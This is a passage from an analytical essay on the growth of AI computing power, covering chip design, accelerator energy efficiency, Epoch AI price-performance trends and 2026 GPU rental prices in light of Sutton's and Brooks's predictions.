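Little of this speed came from using the newest transistors. Hsu estimated that a new design on a more advanced manufacturing process could raise a chip's speed more than tenfold. The number of chips depended on money. Hsu wrote that IBM could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster out of the same chips "if willing to spend the money". The newspaper article *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) puts IBM's cost for the victory at about $5 million.

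Hsu's figures imply that Deep Blue was roughly a thousand times as fast as a good chess program on a personal computer of the time. If computation per dollar doubled every 18 months, a personal computer would have taken about 15 years to catch up, until around 2012. A cheap program of championship strength arrived sooner. The commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, and a year later Alterio found the home version on sale for $137.50. IBM's money and custom chips produced the result early, which fits Sutton's view that cheaper computation would have produced it eventually.

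AlphaGo got its computing power in a similar way. *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) reports that AlphaGo ran on Google's TPUs in the match against Lee. These accelerators improved performance per watt about tenfold, which Jouppi compares to jumping seven years ahead on Moore's law. Google had built them for its own data centres, so a university group with a better idea for a Go program couldn't have bought the same hardware.

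DeepMind (2017) lists the hardware used by successive versions of AlphaGo. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 used 176 GPUs rated at over 40,000 watts. The version that played Lee Sedol used 48 TPUs rated at about 10,000 watts, and the next two versions used four TPUs each. DeepMind attributes the later gains mostly to better algorithms. These counts cover only the hardware used to play the games and exclude the computation for training, which matters a lot for a program that learns.

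Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, with processors that were 100 times as good and 75 times as numerous. On a logarithmic scale, better chips and a bigger machine contributed almost equally to the growth. The factor of 75 is doubtful, though. They describe Deep Blue as 30 chips with 16 processors each and assume that modern chips are built similarly, but Hsu describes 480 separate chess chips. They also add 1,920 general processors and 280 GPUs to the 48 TPUs, which may combine the hardware of two versions of AlphaGo.

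Cheap transistors still helped in both cases. Each of Deep Blue's chess chips contained about 1.5 million, which a small research team could never have afforded in the 1960s. But IBM and Google got far more computation than the price trend alone would have provided, because they could pay for specialized chips and use many of them. Thompson doubts that this can replace Moore's law, and told MIT News that in many areas "other sources of innovation will not be able to compensate" for gains as large as those from Moore's law. A company can switch from general processors to specialized chips only once, and any further gains have to come from better specialized chips.

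## Chip designs that kept computing power growing

Heat limits how much power a chip can draw, so its speed depends on how much energy each operation takes. A chip that draws 100 watts and uses 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation does a trillion operations a second. If its designers cut the energy to one picojoule, it does a hundred trillion. Dennard scaling used to reduce this energy with every generation of transistors. After it failed, designers saved energy mostly by building accelerators, which use less energy for everything other than arithmetic.

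### Where the energy goes

A general-purpose processor spends almost none of its energy on arithmetic. In his conference slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, estimates that one instruction on an Arm processor uses about 250 picojoules. Adding two 16-bit numbers uses only 0.032 picojoules. The processor spends the rest fetching and decoding the instruction, retrieving the numbers and predicting which instruction comes next. This extra work helps an ordinary program run a single sequence of steps quickly, but it's mostly wasted on a neural network, which repeats the same multiplications and additions on millions of numbers.

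A GPU has many cores that are simpler than a CPU's and don't predict which instructions come next. In Dally's figures, which assume an old manufacturing process, each GPU instruction still has an overhead of about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules. Having many cores makes the chip fast, but every core has the same overhead for each instruction.

NVIDIA's solution was the matrix instruction, which it introduced in its V100 accelerator in 2017. One instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of numbers and adds the result to a third grid. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, and the chip pays the overhead once for all of them. The table gives the energy for one multiplication and addition, in picojoules:

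| | Arithmetic | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, one per instruction | 4.6 | 30 | 34.6 |
| 16-bit numbers, one per instruction | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| 16-bit numbers, 64 per instruction | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit numbers, 64 per instruction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last row is a calculation from Dally's energy figures, with a 32-bit running total. Going from 32 bits to 16 saves only 9% of the energy when every multiplication has its own instruction. The matrix instruction then cuts the energy by a factor of 14. Precision matters much more once the instruction overhead is small, and going from 16 bits to 8 saves nearly two-thirds of the remaining energy.

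Shorter numbers save energy because a chip multiplies much like a person doing long multiplication, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Halving the number of digits in each number cuts the work to about a quarter.

Moving numbers can take even more energy than processing instructions. Reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying it. If the chip uses the number 200 times before discarding it, the read adds only about 3 picojoules to each multiplication. Much of accelerator design is about reusing numbers in this way.

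### Google's first TPU

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) measured the accelerator that Google put in its data centres in 2015. Google began the project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force it to double its data centres. It built the chip only for inference, which means running a trained network.

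The TPU reuses numbers with a systolic array, a grid of 256 × 256 cells that pass numbers to their neighbours:

1. The chip loads one weight, a number the network learned in training, into each cell.
2. Input numbers enter from the left and move one cell to the right on each tick of the clock.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum down.
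4. Finished sums come out at the bottom.

The chip reads each input from its large memory once and uses it in 256 cells. The array has 65,536 cells, each doing two operations per clock tick. At 700 million ticks a second, it can do 92 trillion operations a second. The control circuits take up just 2% of the chip.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA K80 GPU from the same period, on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. The ranges come from two ways of averaging the six results.

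| TPU's advantage over | Intel Haswell processor | NVIDIA K80 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 15–29× | 13–15× |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 17–34× | 14–16× |
| Performance per watt, without the host processor | 41–83× | 25–29× |

The figure of 30 to 80 times the performance per watt in the paper's abstract comes from the last row. The row for the whole server is more relevant to the cost of computation, because an accelerator can't run without a host. That row is still indirect evidence of cost, since Google would not publish prices and Jouppi and colleagues used power as a stand-in.

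The TPU's manufacturing process was the same generation as the K80's and a generation older than the Intel processor's, so its advantage didn't come from better transistors. Some of the advantage came from using 8-bit whole numbers, which was possible because inference usually tolerates lower precision than training. David Patterson, the probable source of Brooks's 20-year figure, co-wrote the paper.

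### Memory bandwidth

The TPU rarely came close to its top speed. Four of the six networks were limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip could read weights from memory. One of them processed 200 examples at a time, so the chip used each weight 200 times per read. The memory supplied 34 billion one-byte weights a second, enough for 6.8 trillion multiplications and as many additions. That total of 13.6 trillion operations a second was 15% of the chip's peak. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion operations a second on this network. They estimated that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would roughly triple its performance.

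Newer accelerators have stacks of memory chips beside the processor, where short, dense wiring can carry much more data. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. That is about a hundred times the first TPU's bandwidth, but arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit operations is about 700 times that of a K80 chip doing 32-bit arithmetic, while its memory bandwidth is only about 21 times as high. The same bandwidth can carry four times as many 8-bit numbers as 32-bit ones, which makes up part of the difference.

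Reading from memory slows language models badly, because they generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 could read them all about 48 times a second, so a single user would get at most 48 tokens a second, and the chip would be using about a third of one percent of its arithmetic speed. A provider can use more of that speed by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each weight it reads for all of them.

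NVIDIA's H200 is close to a controlled experiment on the effect of memory. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, it has the same processor as the H100 and differs only in its memory, yet it produces up to 1.9 times as much text from a model with 70 billion weights. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so the rest of the gain presumably comes from its larger memory capacity, which lets it serve more users at once.

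The largest models don't fit in one accelerator's memory, so the speed of the links between chips matters too. Engineers can cut a grid of weights into four bands and give each band to a different chip. Each chip does a quarter of the multiplication, and then the chips exchange results before the next step. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a talk at the National University of Singapore, Dally said that each Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 trillion bytes a second with others, twice the H100's rate. One cabinet connects 72 of these GPUs. NVIDIA's switches also add up the chips' results as they pass through, which halves the traffic.

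Counting operations per second misses improvements like these. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and links between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combined the index with chip sales data and reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

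Most of that growth could come from buying more chips. But the ratio between the two figures implies that each unit of raw computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Agents are probably a favorable case, because they generate a lot of text one token at a time and so benefit more from faster memory than work that already keeps the arithmetic units busy does.

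### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally charts the peak inference speed of NVIDIA's accelerators from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. That's a gain of about a thousandfold in ten years, or a doubling every year. He divides it into four factors:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lower number precision, from 32 bits to 8 | 16× |
| Complex instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5× |
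| Better manufacturing | 2.5× |
| Sparsity | 2× |

The factors multiply to 1,000, but sparsity is the easiest one to challenge. A trained network usually works about as well if engineers set many of its smallest weights to zero and retrain it. Recent NVIDIA chips can double their speed by skipping zeros if two of every four weights are zero. A network without this pattern gets no benefit, so its total gain is about 500-fold.

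The factor of 16 for precision comes from counting each halving of the bits as a factor of four. That's about right for the energy of multiplication, but not for the speed of a chip. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, about twice as many. At that rate, two halvings would speed up the chip by a factor of about four, not 16.

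The factor of 12.5 for complex instructions is close to the 14-fold saving in the energy table. Dally's slides make the overhead seem to fall even faster, from 2,000% to 16%, because the first figure is relative to the arithmetic and the second to the total. Multiplying the factors for precision and instructions gives 200, but in Dally's own energy figures, going from a 32-bit multiplication with full overhead to an 8-bit one with no overhead reduces energy by a factor of only 115.

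Higher power use probably explains much of the difference. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, while Jouppi and colleagues list 150 watts for a K80 chip, which is from the same generation as the K20X. Dally's breakdown has no factor for power, although some of the thousandfold gain must have come from chips using more of it.

In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally extended the chart to Blackwell, which brought the gain to 5,000-fold over 12 years. The factor for precision rose from 16 to 32 because Blackwell can use 4-bit numbers, and the factor for manufacturing rose from 2.5 to 3. He also added a factor of two for Blackwell's doubled silicon, which he admitted was cheating a little.

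The fivefold gain from Hopper to Blackwell came from using half as many bits (2×), twice as much silicon (2×) and better manufacturing (1.2×). Doubling the silicon makes a GPU faster but doesn't make computation cheaper unless silicon gets cheaper. This helps explain why performance per dollar grows by only 49% a year in Epoch AI's figures, while performance per chip doubles every year in Dally's.

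Dally says that the computation needed to train a leading model grew by a factor of 10 million between 2012 and 2024. Better chips account for a factor of 5,000. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from running thousands of GPUs together, which depends on budgets rather than chip design.

### Which gains can happen again

Chip designers have little instruction overhead left to remove. Dally puts it at about 11% in current GPUs, so eliminating it would make them at most about 12% more efficient. Lowering number precision could bring larger gains, but these are limited too. Going from 4 bits to 1, the minimum, would cut the energy of multiplication by at most a factor of 16. It would make the chip only four times as fast if each halving of precision doubles speed, as on the H100.

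Engineers can still make better use of the bits they have. NVIDIA's 4-bit format uses a separate scale for each small group of numbers and a carefully chosen range, which Dally says makes it about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit format. He also wants to store numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. Sparsity could yield another factor of two if networks worked well with only one nonzero weight in four. These gains are useful but much smaller than the factor of 200 that Dally attributes to precision and matrix instructions in the H100.

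Better manufacturing can continue for longer, but Dally's factor of 3 over 12 years amounts to a doubling every seven and a half years. Going by the process names, from 28 nanometres to 4, the factor would be about seven, but the names no longer match real lengths. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an NVIDIA blog post, that each new processor now requires fresh inventions instead.

The best evidence that the largest gain from specialization happens only once may be the number of operations per watt. These figures use the makers' peak speeds and rated power, without sparsity:

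| Chip | In use from | Number format | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell | 2015 or earlier | 8-bit | 2.6 | 145 | 0.018 |
| NVIDIA K80 (one chip) | 2015 or earlier | 32-bit | 2.8 | 150 | 0.019 |
| Google's first TPU | 2015 | 8-bit | 92 | 75 | 1.2 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 8-bit | 2,000 | 700 | 2.9 |

Operations per watt grew about 150-fold from the K80 to the H100, which looks like a return to the best years of Dennard scaling, but only 2.3-fold in the roughly seven years from the TPU to the H100. The second figure understates the improvement, because the H100 can also train networks and its 700 watts include very fast memory. Still, the TPU had already captured most of the savings from short numbers and matrix arithmetic, and progress after that was much slower.

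The H100 also wastes little energy on arithmetic at full speed. *Exstill* (2026) describes a circuit that does an 8-bit multiplication and addition for 0.246 picojoules. At its peak, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per multiplication and addition, counting the whole chip, so even if everything else on the chip used no energy, the total would fall by less than a factor of three. In practice, accelerators rarely run at their peak, and better memory could still save a lot of energy.

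In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University argued that specialization can't replace better transistors for long. They estimated how much of accelerators' gains came from better transistors and how much from better design. They concluded that design gains run out once engineers have found a good way to do a particular computation, and that further progress then depends mostly on more and better transistors.

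Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing is compatible with this because it measures only how much better manufacturing improved performance per watt. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, compared with about 7 billion in the K20X. Designers needed the extra transistors to build the H100's matrix units, but Dally counts the resulting speed under instructions and precision. Fuchs and Wentzlaff are probably right about mature accelerators, but their argument doesn't apply to the initial switch from a general processor. The first TPU shows that this switch can give a large gain without better transistors.

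### Brooks's prediction of lock-in

A chip that multiplies large grids of numbers can run any network that consists mostly of such multiplications. Brooks's prediction that a new problem would need a new chip was therefore already wrong when he made it. The six networks in the TPU study were of three types, and Google used them for tasks including search ranking, translation, image recognition and Go. The V100 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, both date from 2017, and the V100 ran transformers even though it was not designed for them.

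However, the speed-ups varied widely. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the Intel processor on one image network but only 1.2 times as fast on one network for processing sequences. A researcher working on the second network had almost no reason to use the TPU.

This is closer to Hooker's worry in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that the networks needed. Neural networks took off only after researchers started using GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year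 later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thinks specialized chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. One example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision meant to cope better with rotated objects. They use operations that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to language models, suggesting that chips optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text. Such claims are hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done on suitable hardware.

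Dally's breakdown suggests that a method that needs 32-bit precision, can't use matrix instructions and has no zeros to skip would have gained a factor of only 2.5 from the changes that gave neural networks a factor of 1,000. This narrows Sutton's advice further, because most of the computation added since 2012 is useful only for one kind of arithmetic. A general method that needs a different kind could lose to a neural network even if it is the better idea.

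*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also shape the hardware. If they develop algorithms for a kind of chip before it is common, they create a market for it. The history of sparsity supports this. Researchers showed that pruned networks worked well, and NVIDIA later built chips that skip zeros. Making a chip more flexible can also take fairly little extra area. *RedMule* (2023) describes a small matrix engine that can replace multiplication and addition with other pairs of operations, such as addition and taking the maximum. Supporting these pairs made the engine only 16% larger, and for one group of them it was 57 times as energy-efficient as eight general-purpose cores.

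But a researcher with an unusual idea usually can't pay for a chip. Hooker says that a new one costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that hardware makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years. Dally now estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. So chip makers will mostly support methods that already have many users. Brooks's worry makes more sense for a new kind of method, though he was wrong to expect a new chip for every new problem.

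### Brooks's prediction about power

Brooks was right that machines would draw more power as they performed better. An H100 draws nearly five times as much power as a K80 chip, and the largest AI developers run many thousands of H100s. But performance rose much faster than power use, at least for neural networks, so the energy needed for a given amount of work fell.

Brooks's example of 2,500 watts for a self-driving car's computers also looks too pessimistic in hindsight. In April 2019, a month after his reply to Sutton, Tesla introduced a computer for its cars that draws about 72 watts. But a driver has to supervise Tesla's system, and a fully driverless car may need more sensors and backup computers. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, draws between 40 and 130 watts. That is still two to six times the 20 watts Brooks gives for a human brain, and a serious load for a small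 robot's battery.

Very small devices can run networks too, if the networks are small. The matrix engine in *RedMule* is meant for training as well as inference, and the group of circuits around it uses about 0.05 watts. This contradicts Brooks's suggestion that small robots could not even run trained networks, although it doesn't mean they could run anything like a large language model.

NVIDIA's researchers have also built a tiny test chip that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt when half of its input numbers are zero. That's about 33 times the H100's figure for 8-bit numbers. Much of the saving comes from running the chip at 0.46 volts instead of its maximum of 1.05. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, this cuts the energy of each switch by a factor of about five. But it also slows the chip's clock from 1,760 million ticks a second to 152 million, so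 doing as many operations a second as before would take nearly twelve times as much silicon. The extra silicon could be worth paying for in a robot with a small battery, but in a data centre it could easily make each operation more expensive.

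## Price records for a unit of computation

Better chips make computation cheaper only if their prices rise more slowly than their performance. The most direct test of Sutton's premise is therefore to track chips' speed per dollar over time. Epoch AI has done this for GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. In both periods, computation per dollar grew exponentially, but more slowly than Sutton's doubling every 18 months. In 2026, however, chip rental prices rose, and the rent for one popular chip nearly quadrupled on one index.

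### GPUs from 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older lists of GPUs into one, with 470 models from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. It left out GPUs from before 2006, partly because most had no published speed in operations per second. For each remaining model, it divided peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by price. It then fitted an exponential trend to the results, and also fitted trends to two smaller groups.

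| GPUs | Models | Doubling time of computation per dollar | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 33% |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 26% |

After 15 years, a fixed budget buys about 70 times as much computation at the rate in the first row, and about 1,000 times as much at Sutton's rate.

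The chips in the second row come from 75 papers on milestone AI models. Their value seems to have improved faster than average, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suspects that part of the difference comes from labs choosing better chips over time, and considers the 2.46-year figure more reliable.

The third row is the least favorable to Sutton. Computation per dollar improved by only 26% a year for a buyer who always chose the best GPU on that measure. The average GPU improved faster, which suggests that some of the overall trend came from ordinary chips catching up with the best ones.

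Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Epoch AI concludes that a doubling time below two years or above three is implausible for this period. It also cites an estimate by the research group AI Impacts that computation per dollar on ordinary processors has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940. For all GPUs, it has grown nearly as fast, tenfold every 8.2 years, even though Dennard scaling failed around the start of the GPU data. The trend continues at a similar rate only if one switches from ordinary processors to GPUs. Brooks objected to that switch, but it is harmless for neural networks.

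### Chips sold from 2023 to 2025

The 2022 dataset counts each GPU model once, so one that hardly anyone bought has as much weight as a bestseller. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI instead added up the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter, covering 24 types, and divided the total by what buyers spent on them in constant dollars.

Performance per dollar grew at a fitted rate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, close to Sutton's 18 months. But it rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

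This makes the 49% less reliable than it looks. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series is flat at the start and climbs quickly later. The quarterly figures also imply a rise of only 2 or 3% in the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell chips already accounted for about four-fifths of spending. The series may have reached another plateau.

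Computation per dollar grows in steps because a given chip gets cheaper only slowly. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13% before adjusting for inflation. Most of the improvement has to come from new generations of chips, and three years of data include only one change of generation.

Government policy also affects the average. NVIDIA designed the H20, a slower chip for China, to comply with US export rules, and it gave only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 the H20 accounted for about a tenth of all spending and lowered the average by nearly 9%. Its sales had almost stopped by the autumn, which produced a little of that year's improvement.

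Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 from 2016 with the GB300 from 2025 is a useful check because it covers several generations. The GB300 delivers 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also growth of about 49% a year over nine years. The agreement between the two figures is reassuring, although both use the same definition of performance and the second depends on which two chips Epoch AI picked.

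The difference between 33% and 49% a year doesn't really show that progress sped up. The first figure is for 32-bit arithmetic on all kinds of GPUs, and the second is for AI chips at whatever precision they run best. The 95% interval for machine learning GPUs in the older dataset is also wide, from 25% to 57% a year, which includes 49%.

The price records are much closer to Sutton's rate than to the twenty-year doubling time that Brooks cited. Over ten years, growth of 33% a year multiplies the computation a dollar buys by 17, and growth of 49% multiplies it by 54. Sutton's rate multiplies it by 100, and a twenty-year doubling time multiplies it by 1.4.

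### How the measure changes the answer

How quickly GPU performance per dollar doubles depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic measured. In one of the earlier estimates that Epoch AI lists, published in 2019, Bergal found that it doubled every 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, every 3 years with 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years with 16-bit numbers and an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI doesn't put much trust in the last figure, which rests on nine chips. But the pattern makes sense, since designers worked hardest on the kinds of arithmetic that neural networks use.

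The 2026 estimate adjusts for number length by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, an H100 performs about 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because it does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

Counting bit-operations gives a cautious estimate of growth. The P100's shortest number format has 16 bits and the GB300's has 4, so a 200-fold rise in bit-operations is a rise of about 800 times in plain operations. Dividing by the 5.5-fold rise in price gives about 145 times as many operations per dollar, or growth of 74% a year. A developer whose model works equally well with 4-bit numbers gets this faster rate, while someone who still needs 32-bit numbers gets far less than the 49% a year measured in bit-operations.

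Both of Epoch AI's price series use peak speed, which real programs don't reach. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares a theoretical model of inference with 111 test runs of a large language model on NVIDIA chips. The model fit best when it assumed that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. If those percentages stayed the same across chip generations, computation would cost more than the series show, but its price would fall at the same rate.

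Computation and memory bandwidth may not get cheaper at the same rate, because makers don't improve every part of a chip at once. A GB300 is 50% faster than a GB200 on 4-bit numbers, but its memory bandwidth is no higher. Epoch AI's price figures imply that it costs about 13% more. Peak 4-bit performance per dollar therefore rises by 32%, while memory bandwidth per dollar falls by about 12%. The newer chip could be worse value for a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory. However, it also has about 50% more memory, which lets it serve more users at once.

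The last choice is whose price to count. Epoch AI uses selling prices for NVIDIA's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, in late 2025 Amazon's Trainium2 gave 4.4 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much. Epoch AI warns that this overstates both chips' value to an outside customer, who would also pay Amazon's or Google's profit.

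A company that switches from NVIDIA's chips to its own can make its computation much cheaper without any advance in technology, but only once. Conversely, a rise in NVIDIA's profit margin would make computation appear to get cheaper more slowly than the technology allowed. A series based on selling prices can't separate changes in profit margin from changes in technology. It also leaves out the cost of the server, the building and the electricity.

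### Rents in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour from cloud companies. The rent for an existing chip would normally fall as better ones come out. If new chips give 49% more computation per dollar each year, the rent for an H100 has to fall by about a third each year to stay competitive.

In 2026 the opposite happened. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose during the year while the price of AI-generated text fell. The rise is easiest to follow for the B200, a Blackwell chip that several companies track:

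| Date in 2026 | Ornn | SemiAnalysis | Silicon Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | | |
| April | $4.95 | $3.68 | |
| Early September | $6.38 | $5.52 | |
| 21 November | | | $6.94 |
| Early December | $8.92 | $6.62 | |

Ornn's spring figures come from the investor Tunguz (2026). The later figures from Ornn and SemiAnalysis come from Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian article titled *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (roughly, "The AI bubble is holding firm"). The other two figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which lists chip rents alongside token prices.

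On Ornn's index, the chip's rent rose 3.9-fold in nine months. If chips improve by 49% a year, it would take about three and a half years to offset that rise. On SemiAnalysis's index, the rent has risen 1.8-fold since April, which would take about a year and a half to offset. The two increases are very different for the same chip, but both are far too large to be noise.

Other chips also became more expensive to rent. Tunguz says the gap between the hourly rents of the B200 and the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 between early March and late April. Subtracting these gaps from the B200's rents gives an H200 rent of about $2.03 an hour in early March and $3.15 six weeks later.

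The reported rental price of an H100 depends heavily on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. An index of completed rentals, which gives more weight to large deals, stood at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in 30 days. The median advertised price was $3.53. By 21 November, Silicon Data put the H100 at $3.10 an hour and the A100, a chip from 2020, at $1.64.

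The publishers collect their prices in different ways. SemiAnalysis says in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it surveys cloud companies and their customers and checks the answers against actual deals, some of which it helps arrange. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) uses published prices and excludes privately negotiated ones. Advertised prices probably overstate what large customers pay. It's safer to follow one index over time than to compare figures from different indexes.

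The rents also show that customers were paying for computation rather than for a particular chip. In Silicon Data's November figures, a B200 cost 2.2 times as much per hour as an H100 and was roughly two and a half times as fast in bit-operations, so renters got only slightly more computation per dollar from the newer chip. But in Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a GB200 gave buyers 76% more performance per dollar of purchase price than an H100. In the rental market, most of that gain seems to have gone to the owners of the chips.

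### Signs of falling rents in late November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A second article, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, cites brokers as its source. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic had returned chips. Parekh adds that new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad could free up more chips.

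The index publishers saw a much smaller change. According to Сизов, Ornn's head of markets described a slight, one-time dip in prices when the limits took effect, and Silicon Data's head of research had seen no evidence of weaker demand. In the week to 28 November, the implied rental price of the B200 rose to $9.52 an hour while that of the B300 fell to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

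These reports are compatible. Even after its cut, SpaceX was charging more than any of the indexes showed for a B200, so it may have been moving towards the market price. An index of completed rentals also leaves out an unrented server until its owner lowers the price enough to find a customer, so the indexes would be late to show any surplus. The evidence up to early December suggests some spare capacity, but not a collapse in rents.

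### Shortage prices and underlying costs

A rent can rise because chips have become more expensive to make, or because customers want more of them than exist. Epoch AI looked at the second possibility in May 2026 by estimating how much text the world's Blackwell chips could generate. It assumed they would all run Kimi K2.6, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The estimate goes like this:

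1. A cabinet of 72 GB200 chips generates about 400,000 tokens a second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.
2. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 27,000 such cabinets, and 21,000 more with GB300 chips.
3. Together they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second.
4. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long programming session, the total drops to 500 million.

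Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI used rough indicators, such as the number of tokens Google processes and how much AI the world's software engineers would use if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. These suggest demand of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. So there was plenty of capacity for short requests, but possibly too little for long ones.

The growth rates matter more than the levels. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, and the number of tokens processed about tenfold. At those rates, demand roughly triples relative to capacity each year, so even a comfortable surplus soon becomes a shortage. The weakness of this comparison is that some tokens take more computation than others. If much of the growth came from small models that use less computation per token, demand for chips grew more slowly than the token count. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem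 and says its demand figures are highly uncertain.

Silicon Data's average price for a million tokens fell from $0.79 to $0.65 in one week of November, even though chip rents had risen. Epoch AI had expected a shortage to make text from large models more expensive, but it had also expected many customers to switch to cheaper models, which lowers the average. Phillips also attributes the fall to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that growth in spending on AI slowed sharply even as people used more of it. If that continues, demand for chips could weaken well before token use does.

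The best evidence that the 2026 rents included a large shortage premium is that short contracts brought in much more per year than long ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what owners of AI data centres earn per megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year, recent three-year contracts over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building the data centre costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, spread over five years.

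Customers on short contracts paid roughly four times what the capacity cost to build, while those on five-year contracts paid one to two times that cost. Some of the long contracts may date from before the rise in rents, and owners always accept less for a guaranteed customer. But it's hard to see why owners would accept a quarter of the short-term price for five years if they expected that price to last.

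Changes in rent also affect how long it takes to recover the cost of a chip. According to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months at early December rents. Nine months at the December rent of $8.92 an hour comes to about $59,000. At the early March rent of $2.31, recovering that amount would have taken almost three years. The chip was the same in both months, so a change in chip technology can't explain the difference.

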